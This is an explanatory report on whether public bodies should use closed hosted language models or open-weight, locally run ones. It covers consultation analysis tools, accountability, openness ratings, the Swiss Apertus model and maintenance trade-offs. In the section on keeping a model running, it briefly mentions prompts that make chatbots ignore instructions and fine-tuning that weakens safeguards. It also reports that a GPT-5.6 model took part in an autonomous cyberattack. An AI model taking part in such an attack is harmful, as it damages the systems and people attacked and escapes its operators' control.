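# Closed and Open-Weight AI Models in Public Institutions: Accountability, Reproducibility and Local Deployment

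## How closed, open-weight and locally run models differ

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns from a very large amount of existing writing. Public bodies use these models to summarise documents, answer enquiries and sort correspondence. Many of the best-known models, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model and sells access to it. Other developers publish models that anyone can download and run. Governments and publicly funded researchers disagree about which kind they should rely on. The dispute involves the accountability of public decisions, the reproducibility of research, cost, security, and the risk that a supplier changes or withdraws its product.

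Suppose a ministry plans to cut rural bus routes and asks the public for comments. A hundred thousand people answer in their own words. The ministry uses a language model to label each response with themes ("access to healthcare", "cost to the taxpayer"), counts the themes, publishes the totals and decides on a smaller cut. A year later, a campaign group alleges that the count hid the objections of disabled passengers, and the ministry has to defend the count, perhaps in court.

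Governments already use AI models to process consultation responses. The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The Incubator, the government's in-house AI team, built a tool called Consult to process them. In July 2026, demand from departments exceeded what the team could supply, and the sign-up notice, *Consult* (2026), gives 2027 for a rollout across government. Canada's industry ministry, ISED (2026), used models from four companies to process more than 64,600 responses about national AI policy.

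### From a response to a label

Suppose one response reads, "The 47 is the only way my mother gets to dialysis." The ministry's software first puts that sentence into a prompt, the text sent to the model, along with an instruction and the approved list of themes. The prompt may also contain a system prompt, a standing instruction that governs the whole exchange. The University of Virginia describes system prompts as hidden in a guide for users of its computing service. A ministry can write its own. The sample code for Consult's labelling software on PyPI, the public library of Python packages, includes a one-sentence system prompt that describes the model as a tool for analysing survey responses. A hosting company can add another system prompt that its customer never sees.

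The software then cuts the text into tokens, fragments that for Claude average about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model itself is a fixed series of arithmetic operations and a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are used in them. The developer sets the weights in pretraining by repeatedly adjusting them to make the program better at predicting the next word in a huge body of text. The developer adjusts them further in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples that teaches the program to follow instructions. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can run the model.

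Running the tokens through the weights gives a score for every token that could come next. The software turns those scores into probabilities and draws one token, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how much chance enters the draw. If candidate i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the model has only two possible labels for the dialysis response, "access to healthcare" with a score of 2 and "isolation" with a score of 1. It picks the healthcare label 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5, and the share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. Two runs at temperature 1 with the same weights and prompt would disagree on about 39% of responses scored like this one (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). The Consult sample code sets the temperature to 0.

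More software then checks the output, may block it, and stores the label. Real systems repeat this process several times. DSIT's *Consult*, the UK science ministry's public record of the tool, describes a chain of model calls that expand the consultation question with context, classify each response as for or against, draft themes from batches of responses, merge duplicate themes and reword the result. A final call then attaches themes to each response and gives a reason. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) explains that the ministry's equivalent tool runs several model calls on each response and keeps a theme only where a majority of them agree. An official who has to defend the label on the dialysis sentence needs to know the settings at every step.

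The serving environment is everything between a model's weights and its answer, including the hardware, software, numerical precision, system prompt and filters. When a closed model runs on someone else's machines, users cannot see most of this environment. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, write that it can include hidden system prompts, filters, web search and undisclosed sampling methods. They attribute three obstacles for researchers to this secrecy: versions change, researchers cannot tell whether behaviour comes from the model itself, and information is withheld.

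Some newer closed models also give the customer fewer controls than older ones did. In 2025 Microsoft listed both temperature and token probabilities as unsupported for the OpenAI reasoning models on its cloud. Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, according to the programming site Real Python. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many developers' models, ignores the setting instead of rejecting it, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. If a ministry requested temperature 0 through OpenRouter, its log would therefore list a setting that had no effect.

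Default settings also change between versions. In Claude Opus 5.5, customers cannot switch off the model's intermediate reasoning, and the text of that reasoning comes back empty unless they request it, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. The default effort level is medium, down from high in the previous version, and Anthropic added a safety filter for biology. These changes may well improve the model's labels, but a method that a ministry tested on one version will not necessarily work on the next. The Department for Transport had to rework and re-evaluate its prompts when it changed models during development.

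### Public weights and control of the machines

"Open" means that anyone can download a model's weights, while "local" means that the institution using the model runs it on its own machines. People often confuse the two.

Michaelov and colleagues define an open-weight model as one released with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a description of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input. The developer may still keep the training data and training code secret. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Neither definition specifies where the model runs. *AI openness*, a briefing from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, distinguishes a model's developer from its provider, the cloud company that hosts it. OpenAI and Google are both developers and providers. In the OECD's 2025 data, Meta only developed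 models, while Deep Infra only hosted models that others had made. A ministry that sends its data to an open-weight model hosted by Deep Infra therefore doesn't control the machines that process it, even though the model's weights are public.

Local deployment means running a model on hardware controlled by the institution or by a public body acting for it. LOTI's *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models* describes a consultation tool for London councils that works either with open-weight models such as GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 on local systems or with models on Amazon's cloud. Closed models can also be installed on a government's own hardware, as they are at the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

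That leaves five arrangements to distinguish. The table shows what each allows the ministry to do, though contract terms vary, most of all for closed-weight models on government hardware.

| Arrangement | What the agency can see | What it can fix in place | What it can log | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the vendor's service | Its own inputs, the outputs, and whatever the vendor documents | Its own prompts and code; a dated model version until the vendor retires it | Requests, answers, the settings it sent, the version name the vendor reports | Prompts and permitted settings; the vendor |
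| Closed model in a government cloud | The same, plus the cloud's security and access arrangements | The same, plus where the data sits, by contract | The same, plus who used the system and when | Prompts, permitted settings, access rules |
| Closed weights on government hardware | The machines and all traffic; the weights and serving software only if the contract allows | Hardware and model copy, for as long as the licence runs | All traffic and the state of the machines | Prompts and access rules; the weights only with the vendor's consent |
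| Open weights on a commercial host | The weights, by downloading them; the host's software and precision only if the host discloses them | A copy of the weights, but not the host's serving environment | Requests and answers; token probabilities where the host offers them | Prompts; the host, while keeping the same model |
| Open weights on the agency's hardware | Weights, internal states, all output probabilities and the serving software | The whole serving environment | All of these, for every response | Everything, including the weights by fine-tuning, within the licence |

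Consult belongs in or near the second row. It ran on GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, inside the UK government's own account on Microsoft's Azure cloud. DSIT states that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI can see the consultation data. This addresses concerns about confidentiality but doesn't explain how the model arrived at a label, and DSIT itself lists the opacity of proprietary models as a risk. A government cloud can also offer a different selection of models. Microsoft, for example, keeps a separate list of the OpenAI models available in Azure Government.

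Users cannot always keep a hosted closed model at a fixed version. OpenAI sells dated versions, which helps, but the version of GPT-5.1 dated 13 November 2025 shuts down on 1 April 2027. If the bus ministry had labelled its responses with that version in December 2026, it would have had about four months to rerun the work, and the campaign group would have arrived too late to do so. Even before a version is withdrawn, poor records can make it impossible to identify. DSIT's record of Consult gives the date of the programming interface, 1 February 2024, in the field for the model version. Michaelov and colleagues count three versions of GPT-4o, the earliest from May 2024, so a reader cannot tell from the record which one produced the labels.

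Commercial hosting of open weights is the easiest arrangement to oversell. Michaelov and colleagues say it solves the problem of shifting versions, and it mostly should, because the weights are public and the customer can name the exact release. But the customer has to trust the host about the numerical precision and software in use, and can check only by running its own copy. Hosts also restrict settings. The documentation for Kimi, the service on which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI offers its own models, lists at least one setting that callers cannot change.

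The bottom row describes what is possible, but an agency may do much less. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own servers and keeps no logs is less able to answer the campaign group than one that uses a closed model and saves every request.

### Degrees of openness

Publishing a model's weights discloses only part of the model. The OECD divides a model into code, documentation and data (it counts the weights as data), and a developer can publish or withhold each one. *Open and European language models* (2026), which the Dutch research organisation TNO wrote with Dutch government purchasing in mind, places models on five levels of openness. The most common are closed, open-weight and fully open. TNO also warns of "open washing", in which a developer advertises the parts it has published and withholds what a scientist or a lawyer would need. A tender for an "open" model therefore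 requires very little unless it names the parts that must be published.

Fully open models are at the far end of the scale, because their developers publish the weights, training data, training code and documentation. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as examples. The bus ministry could search such a model's training data for the responses it had used to test the system, since this overlap can make a model look better than it is. It could not do this with an open-weight model whose training data is secret, even if it ran the model on its own servers.

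### Accountability and reproducibility

Accountability is a public body's duty to explain a decision, let others check and challenge it, and answer for it. A procedure is reproducible if someone else can rerun it and get the same result. A process can be accountable without being reproducible, or reproducible without being accountable, though advocates of open-weight models tend to claim that these models provide both.

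Suppose the ministry runs an open-weight model on its own hardware at temperature 0 and publishes the code, the prompts, the responses and which exact version of the weights it used. A university reruns the job and gets the same 100,000 labels, including "cost to the taxpayer" for the dialysis sentence. The procedure is reproducible, but the ministry is not accountable for it if no official approved the themes, nobody will explain the label, and the woman who wrote the sentence cannot contest it.

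Now suppose the ministry used a closed model that the vendor has since withdrawn, so nobody can rerun it. Officials approved the list of themes, and staff checked a random sample and corrected the errors. The ministry kept every response beside its label, and a named official is responsible for the report. The campaign group can still read and recount the responses from disabled passengers and show that the published totals are wrong.

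In Canada, ISED published its full data file, and journalists ran their own keyword count of the submissions, as BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* recounts. When they asked how the ministry had weighted its AI classification, the minister's office referred them to the public summary and the data file. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, criticized the government for what it had not said about the results. Critics could do this without access to any of the four companies' models, but repeating the ministry's classification would require the prompts, the settings and the exact model versions.

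The older method was not strictly reproducible either. When the Incubator for AI had pairs of reviewers check the same 17,000 responses, the two reviewers chose identical themes only 65% of the time. In a larger set, single reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 73% of responses. Both figures probably overstate agreement, because every reviewer started from Consult's proposed labels. In the Department for Transport's tests, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its tool scored 0.93 against people who had amended its output and 0.75 against people who had worked without seeing it, though the two tests used different sets of questions.

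DSIT and the Department for Transport both offer human review as their main safeguard, but review is weaker when the reviewer sees the machine's answer first. DSIT lets officials edit any label and provides no appeals process because, it says, the tool makes no decisions. The Department for Transport gives its analysts a written rationale for each theme and holds the human decision-maker accountable for any resulting policy. Both departments could keep these rules if they moved to an open-weight model on their own servers.

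## The case for open-weight models on public infrastructure

Advocates of open-weight models start with the official who has to defend a label that another organisation's machine produced. They rarely write the argument out in full, but it rests on four premises:

1. A public body has to explain how it uses its power, and other people have to be able to check the explanation.
2. If a model helped to make the decision, checking the decision means checking the model. The model must therefore stay fixed, and outsiders must be able to inspect it.
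3. A closed model on the vendor's service meets neither condition, because the vendor can change or withdraw it and keeps the weights and most of the serving environment secret.
4. An open-weight model on hardware that the public body controls can meet both.

If all four hold, public bodies should run open-weight models on machines that they or another public body control, at least where a model influences decisions about people.

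Hardly anyone in the dispute rejects the duty to explain, and many legal systems already impose one. Premise 2 is easier to overstate, because the need for a fixed model depends on whether anyone can check its output without it. In the bus consultation, the campaign group could expose a wrong total by recounting, whichever model had produced it. But suppose the ministry had asked a model to score 2,000 grant applications from 0 to 100 for "community benefit", and a village hall missed the cut with 61. No recount could show that the score should have been 68. An auditor would want to resubmit the application with only the name of the village changed and see whether the score moved, which requires the same model that gave the 61.

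Inspecting an open-weight model means experimenting on it, since nobody can tell why it gave a particular score by reading its billions of weights. With the weights, an auditor can resubmit altered applications for as long as the audit lasts, see how close the model came to a different score, and examine the values it computed along the way. An auditor can resubmit applications to a hosted closed model too, but only while the vendor offers that version, and the vendor decides how much else to reveal.

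Civic technologists, who build software for citizens dealing with the state, make the complaint about closed models in premise 3 most plainly. One example is *Running open LLM models* by mySociety, a British charity whose websites help people make freedom-of-information requests (WhatDoTheyKnow) and contact their representatives (WriteToThem). The charity worries about becoming tied to one supplier, about a model becoming unavailable or changing in price, and about important parts of its work disappearing into a black box. Dated model versions partly answer the complaint, because each stays unchanged for months. Premise 3 is therefore often false over a few weeks, but nearly always true over the years that an appeal or a court case can take.

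mySociety also tried out premise 4. WriteToThem asks its users to fill in a survey, and the charity wanted a model to describe groups of similar answers in readable words, which is close to the bus ministry's job. It used OLMo 2, a fully open model, in the version with 7 billion weights. At the usual two bytes each, those weights take up 14 gigabytes. The charity downloaded a copy with the weights rounded to about four bits, or half a byte, which cuts the total to around 4 gigabytes and just fitted on a laptop's graphics processor. The model gave useful results with no outside service involved. It was also slower than OpenAI's service, needed more detailed prompts, and took some fiddling to install. The larger OLMo 2, with 32 billion weights, is the one that scores close to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. mySociety gives no accuracy figures, so the experiment establishes that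 a small organisation can do this, and leaves open how good the descriptions were.

### Confidentiality, suppliers and local languages

Three more arguments for open weights do not involve auditing, and a reader who finds premise 2 too strong could still accept them.

Confidentiality is one reason to run an open-weight model locally. mySociety's WriteToThem survey asks people to leave out personal information, but enough of them include it that the charity treats the whole dataset as personal and keeps it on its own machines. The charity also uses a fine-tuned version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to flag immigration correspondence on WhatDoTheyKnow. The UK government addressed the same concern by running Consult on a closed model inside its own Azure account. That arrangement relies on a contract and on Microsoft's access controls, whereas with a local model the text stays on the institution's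 own server. Whether the difference matters in practice depends on how well the institution secures that server.

A second argument is that open-weight models can reduce dependence on suppliers. TNO, writing for the Dutch government, calls it essential to encourage open-source models and European alternatives, and cites recent geopolitical developments as a reason to look critically at digital dependencies. It judges whether a model is European by who develops and governs it, where its data and infrastructure are, and whether it was trained on European languages and values. A model can easily be open or European without being both. OLMo is fully open but American. Mistral 3, from the French developer Mistral, suits European governments that want to keep data local, but the European Open Source AI Index judged in December 2025 that it set no new standard for openness.

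The events of 2026 made the risk of a public institution being cut off from an AI model less hypothetical. For this risk, the location of the machines matters more than the developer's nationality, because nobody can recall a downloaded file. But a ministry that downloads a foreign model still relies on its developer for improved versions, and almost certainly on a foreign company for chips.

The third argument is about languages that vendors neglect. Data & Society's *What If Municipal Governments Built Their Own AI Models?* describes Boston, where local law requires the city to offer services in a list of languages that includes Cape Verdean Creole. More than 40,000 people in the Boston area speak it, but Google's free translation tools, which many city employees use, do not support it. Cities also have little leverage over vendors. In 2023, San Jose asked Google how its translation service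 used data, got no answer, and later founded the GovAI Coalition so that local governments could ask vendors such questions together.

Data & Society, an American research institute, proposes that cities pool data and staff to jointly build models or maintain open ones. It acknowledges that Google's platform needs more than 30,000 pairs of translated sentences before its model improves much, while cities together might manage 1,000, so adapting an existing model may make more sense than training a new one. It also suggests that a pilot continue only if a board drawn from the language community regularly reauthorises it. A city could set up such a board whatever model it used. The Boston case is incomplete evidence for open weights because it documents a gap in a commercial product but includes no trial of an open model on Cape Verdean Creole. Switzerland has run something closer to such a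 trial with Romansh.

### The July 2026 open letter

Businesses backed open weights on 24 July 2026, when more than 250 organisations signed the letter in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signers argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect competition to lower costs. They also argue that customers who hold the weights can control their data and avoid lock-in to one provider. With open weights, they add, many researchers will find faults that a single company would miss. They concede that a developer loses control of weights on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

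Most of the signers would gain from the policy they recommend. An agency that stops using a vendor's closed model has to buy or rent machines, and the signers include the hardware companies Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo. Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave and Together AI, which also signed, could sell hosting to agencies that don't want to run the model themselves. Two other signers, Meta and Mistral, publish open-weight models. The list also includes investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and a few non-profit organisations, including Mozilla, EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation, but no government bodies or universities.

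OpenAI and Google differ from the other signatories because they earn money from closed models that an agency might stop using. But both also publish open-weight models (GPT-OSS and Gemma), and the letter would not require them to release the weights of GPT or Gemini. Anthropic, which sells only closed models, did not sign.

A commercial interest does not make an argument wrong, and mySociety makes the same point about lock-in with much less to sell. The letter is weaker evidence because it contains no figures or case studies. Its signers want American policymakers to avoid restricting open weights and to pay for computing access and shared datasets. That supports leaving public bodies free to choose an open-weight model, but does not show that they should. The signers even recommend keeping the most capable models for the hardest problems.

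### Why some advocates want the training data too

*Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, defends having both closed and open models. It also argues that many users need weights they can run and adapt but would gain little from knowing how the developer produced them, a point on which advocates of openness disagree.

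The weights are enough to run and adapt a model, but auditing it can also require the training data. Suppose the bus ministry finds that its model tends to label complaints from rural areas as "isolation" and similar complaints from cities as "access to healthcare". With the weights, the ministry can measure the pattern precisely, but to look for a source, it has to search the training data for how people wrote about villages. Officials also need to see the data to find out whether a developer used a newspaper's archive against its wishes, or whether test questions overlap with the training data. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) complain in *Apertus* that open-weight developers often reveal very little about their data beyond the number of tokens.

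DataEthics.eu, citing two researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, says the public needs openness to analyse risks, assessors need it for audits, scientists need it to reproduce results, and end users need it for legal liability. mySociety adds the ethical argument that fully open models avoid the problems of training on copyrighted work, and that their existence undercuts the claim that a country must give up its creators' rights to get the benefits of AI.

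The stricter view also has limits, because finding prejudiced passages about villages in the training data would not prove that they caused the labels. To prove that, someone would have to retrain the model without them, which takes millions of hours of processor time for a large model. Searching the data can rule out explanations and settle whether it contained a particular document, but will seldom explain a particular label.

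Publishing the training data does not make a model fair. BBQ is a test of social bias on which a higher score means less bias. The largest current version of Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, scored 58.6% on it before fine-tuning. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 63.0%, though its training data is secret. Apertus's developers published both scores.

A model can have open weights without being fully open, which leaves room for openwashing, the selective advertising that TNO warns of. The term dates from 2009 and is modelled on "greenwashing". Meta's Llama is the best-known disputed case in AI. Meta has called it open source since 2023, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, objects that Llama's licences restrict who may use the model and for what. This matters to a Dutch ministry because some of the later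 licences exclude users in the European Union.

The EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some of its duties, as TNO points out, which gives developers another reason to seek the open-source label. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) cited this incentive as the reason for their survey in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, which judged supposedly open systems on 14 dimensions.

Their university now hosts the European Open Source AI Index, which publishes such assessments. Five of its 14 criteria cover what a developer has released: the weights and training data of both the base model and the fine-tuned model that people use, and the training code. Six concern documentation, such as descriptions of the code and hardware, a scientific paper, and a datasheet describing each dataset's contents. The last three cover access, including the licence. Publishing weights directly satisfies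 two of the 14. Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, did so badly in August 2025 that the index called it a new record in open-washing.

Such a list is more useful to a purchasing officer than any single label. An agency that only wants to keep citizens' letters on its own server needs the weights and a suitable licence. An agency that expects questions about discrimination or copyright should also ask for the training data.

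### Apertus, a fully open model from public institutions

Switzerland has tried to meet the stricter demand with public money. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed the Apertus models (Latin for "open") with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano. The three institutions released the first version in September 2025, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and promised in EPFL's *Apertus* that the entire development process would be openly accessible. At two bytes per weight, the smaller model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good workstation can supply, and the larger needs about 140, which requires a server with several data-centre processors.

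Both sizes were trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them in languages other than English. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that they used only openly available sources and removed material from any website that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including copies that others had collected before the site opted out. They also changed the training procedure to make the model less able to repeat its sources word for word. The release included the weights, copies of the model from intermediate stages of training, the scripts for rebuilding the training data, the training code and the tests.

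Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. It accepts images and audio, can reason at length before it answers, and handles inputs of up to 262,144 tokens, four times as many as before. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) define full openness as open weights, data, code, recipes and values. "Values" refers to a published charter that guided part of the fine-tuning. Critics can use it to compare the model's behaviour with what its makers intended.

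Even this release has incomplete documentation. *Apertus v1.5* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, assesses the public summary of training data that the EU requires from developers of general-purpose models. The lab gave the summary 54% for transparency, a grade of C, mainly because the developers declared that they had used web crawlers but gave no details. The grade applies to the summary and not to the data, which anyone can download, but a busy official is more likely to read the summary.

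### How well Apertus works

In its developers' own tests, Apertus scored below the best open-weight models of its class, with the largest gaps in reasoning, mathematics and code. The table gives the average scores that Xu and colleagues report for models before fine-tuning. OLMo 3 comes from Ai2, an American non-profit research institute that also publishes its data and code.

| Average score (%) | Apertus 1.5 (70 billion weights, fully open) | OLMo 3 (32 billion, fully open) | Qwen3.5 (27 billion, open-weight) |
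|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 47.3 | 51.5 | 67.7 |
| Reasoning, mathematics and code | 58.3 | 67.5 | 82.8 |
| Multilingual tasks | 52.3 | 46.4 | 53.6 |

Qwen3.5 scores highest in every row with well under half as many weights as Apertus, so it is also cheaper to run. OLMo 3 beats Apertus on knowledge and reasoning but does clearly worse on languages. The developers of OLMo 3 and Apertus both publish their data, so openness cannot explain the difference between these two models, though it may explain part of the gap between them and Qwen. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national programme that adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, told Swissinfo in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that being truly open source rules out some data and that this lowers performance. Apertus has improved since its first version, which averaged 42.6% on reasoning, mathematics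 and code.

The project's strongest results are in Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned version 1.5 for Romansh and asked bilingual judges to rate translations from German into Sursilvan, a regional variety, without knowing which model had produced them. The smaller Apertus model scored 77 out of 100, up from 52 for the first version. EuroLLM, a European model nearly three times its size, scored 3.5, and a Mistral model of the same size scored zero.

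The judges came from the team and its professional network, which calls for some caution, but this is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation for Romansh speakers, also reported a marked improvement in October 2026 and credited its own translation system with part of it. This is the best support so far for the argument from neglected languages. Fine-tuning requires only the weights, so this evidence does not favour full openness in particular. The method did not work for Bernese German, where translations scored 34, slightly worse than before.

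*Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) reports the test closest to ordinary public service. Liip, the Zurich agency behind the report, ran it on ZüriCityGPT, its chatbot that answers residents' questions from the city's official web pages. Liip put the same 20 questions to a version running on the larger Apertus and to one running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its OpenAI family. On a scale from 1 to 6, Apertus averaged 4.70 and Luna 5.15. Liip's software also rated answers to real users, marking 59% of Apertus's and 87% of Luna's as good. For how closely answers kept to the source documents, Apertus scored 0.56 and Luna 0.84.

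These figures compare two whole systems. Apertus cost roughly four times as much per token on its Swiss commercial host, so Liip gave it half as much source text, and a different search component chose that text. When Apertus declined to name the mayor, Liip attributed this to the search component. But a city has to buy a whole system, and here the one with the open model cost more per token and did somewhat worse.

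None of this seems to trouble the developers much. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in the release statement from the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) that Apertus is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models. The canton of Ticino uses a fine-tuned version to translate sensitive government documents in-house, and its migration office benefits most, according to Swissinfo. Apertus has been downloaded four million times, but the at least 70 outside deployments the developers know of are a better indication of its use.

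### What the public money bought

The main training run for the first version used around 6 million processor hours on Alps, the national supercomputer, under a grant from the centre that operates it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a clean run would occupy 4,096 of Alps's 10,752 processors for about 90 days and use 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 1,100 households use in a year at 4,500 kilowatt-hours each. Those figures exclude failed runs, staff and all work on version 1.5. Nvidia supplied the processors, so public ownership of the machines did not end dependence on an American supplier.

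In return, Switzerland got a model that anyone may use commercially, a team that knows how to build the next one, and a hosted service that lets Swiss academics use Apertus without going to a company. The model is not near the frontier, however. In a Swissinfo article, an engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino firm that works with Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. The article also reports a debate over how much of the country's public computing capacity the project should use.

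A canton that wanted only a private translation service could have fine-tuned an existing open-weight model with a tiny fraction of that effort. The spending makes sense if one accepts the stricter view that public bodies need to know what data their models were trained on, or values the expertise for its own sake.

### The premises that need evidence

The duty to explain is a matter of law and political principle, which experiments can't settle. The other premises and the three side arguments concern how machines, vendors and public bodies behave, and any of them could be false.

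An open-weight model on a ministry's server is fixed in the sense premise 2 requires only if it gives the dialysis sentence the same label next year. Researchers can test this by running the same model on the same text many times. Access to the weights helps accountability only if auditors who have it find errors that auditors of a hosted model miss, and if officials can explain the findings in terms a citizen understands. For stability to justify the trouble of running one's own model, vendors would have to change or withdraw theirs often enough and with little enough warning. It is far from obvious that a town's IT department can protect a server about as well as Microsoft protects Azure, as the argument from confidentiality assumes.

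Capability matters to all of these, since even a perfectly auditable model fails disabled passengers if it mislabels their objections. Which model performs best probably depends on the task. Apertus is far ahead of its tested rivals on Romansh but behind a cheap OpenAI model on questions about Zurich. The word "can" in premise 4 also needs testing in real offices, because an agency gains nothing from weights its staff have no time to examine. Ticino would be a good place to look, but neither CSCS nor Swissinfo gives an error rate for the translations there.

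## The case for hosted closed models

Suppose the bus ministry tries two models on responses that its staff have already labelled. A hosted closed model mislabels 6% of them, and the best open-weight model the ministry can run mislabels 9%. Across 100,000 responses, the open-weight model would make 3,000 more errors, some of them in objections from disabled passengers. Staff who checked a random 2,000 responses would correct only about 60 of the extra errors. Defenders of hosted models think the ministry owes its passengers the more accurate count, even if it comes from a model that nobody outside the vendor can inspect.

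The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, writes in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, "Governments often need the best available technology, not the best open technology." CFG wants European governments to buy more open-weight models, but it objects to requiring them where they are materially worse, because poor services would discredit the whole policy.

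American policy also supports this case. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), told agencies to improve public services and apply the best of American AI. Vendors agree, though they have a commercial interest. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* that public servants should have the best tools available, and offered governments at every level free licences and half-price usage. The licence normally costs $15 per user per month, so a council with 1,000 users would save $180,000 a year while the offer lasts.

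The argument holds only for tasks that closed models do better. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that they are about four months behind closed ones, and judges that either kind can do tasks of under eight hours. Labelling a sentence about a bus takes a person a few seconds, so the ministry might find no difference. An agency that wants a model to search decades of benefits software for errors is more likely to find a difference. The best model for a task is sometimes open, as Apertus was for Romansh. An agency therefore has to test models on its own work to learn whether the argument applies.

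### Keeping a model running

If someone finds a prompt that makes a chatbot ignore its instructions, the vendor of a hosted model can add a filter for every customer that afternoon. A ministry running its own copy of a model has to learn of the problem, find or build a fix, test it and install it. CFG argues that the leading vendors' advantage increasingly lies in what surrounds the weights, such as safety tools, compliance work and the staff to keep improving both. Open-weight models do not come with these by default.

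The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* describes the same trade-off for officials. A department that hosts its own model gains control but becomes responsible for keeping it secure and up to date, and needs specialist staff. A department that calls a vendor's model through an API can still filter the inputs and outputs itself. Many agencies short of technical staff see buying from a vendor as their only viable option, according to *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of the software that educational institutions buy to identify struggling students.

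Staff who adapt a model can also damage it without noticing. *Beyond the Binary*, a report for CFG (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning, and standard tests often missed the change. This matters to organisations that fine-tune their own models, as mySociety does.

CFG supports its case by citing fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each European vacancy in advanced AI engineering. But that figure covers people who can develop cutting-edge models, while a ministry needs people who can run one, or can pay someone else to run an open-weight model. The UK playbook lists Amazon Bedrock and IBM watsonx.ai, which host both open and commercial models. Much of the maintenance argument therefore favours hosting, whether the model is open-weight or closed.

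Continuous maintenance also conflicts with keeping a model fixed. A filter that quickly protects every customer may also change how the ministry's software treats a letter about violence on a night bus. Vendors have security failures too. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that GPT-5.6 reached US agencies through a service with FedRAMP authorisation, the federal security approval for cloud services. Weeks earlier, one of the GPT-5.6 models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack.

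### Accountability without the weights

Many defenders of hosted models reject premise 2 of the case for open weights, that checking a decision means checking the model. In their view, accountability belongs to the institution and its procedures. Ministries already rely on doctors whose judgement they cannot retrace and on software whose code they have never seen, and they still answer for the result.

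Coglianese and Lehr (2019) give this view a legal basis in a study of American federal law. They distinguish "fishbowl transparency", the public's ability to see what government is doing, from "reasoned transparency", the government's explanation of why it acted. Machine learning mainly threatens reasoned transparency, but the law requires less explanation than many critics assume. An agency generally has to show that it considered the relevant factors and that its choice follows rationally from the facts. It does not have to publish everything, and freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets. Coglianese and Lehr conclude that a general account of how an algorithm works can be enough to satisfy the law.

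Supporters of hosted closed models cite a 2016 Wisconsin case in which a defendant named Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had consulted a risk score from a company that kept its formula secret. The state's supreme court rejected the challenge. The company had released the list of variables, and the score used only public records and Loomis's own answers, so he could check whether the facts were right.

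That reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, which has no short list of variables. The village hall that scored 61 could check that the ministry had submitted the right application and could read the instructions in the prompt, but it could not find out which sentence had lowered its score. The Wisconsin score was also only one factor in the sentencing decision.

Coglianese and Lehr's distinction between a supplement and a decision-maker is more useful here. If officials have sufficient reasons of their own, the model is a supplement and the agency can defend the decision on those reasons. If the model's output is the only justification, the model is in effect the decision-maker, even when an official signs the form. The ministry would fail this standard if one officer approved 2,000 scores in an afternoon. It could meet the standard by having an officer read every application near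 the cut-off and write reasons against published criteria, and a second officer hear appeals without seeing the score. The village hall would then be contesting a person's reasons, and nobody would need the weights.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold algorithms to a standard that no human official meets, and review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too. Hill rejects this argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, and Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations. One reason to want a higher standard is that a prejudiced model affects all 2,000 files rather than only those on one grants officer's desk, and another is that a tribunal can question the officer.

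### What a contract can secure

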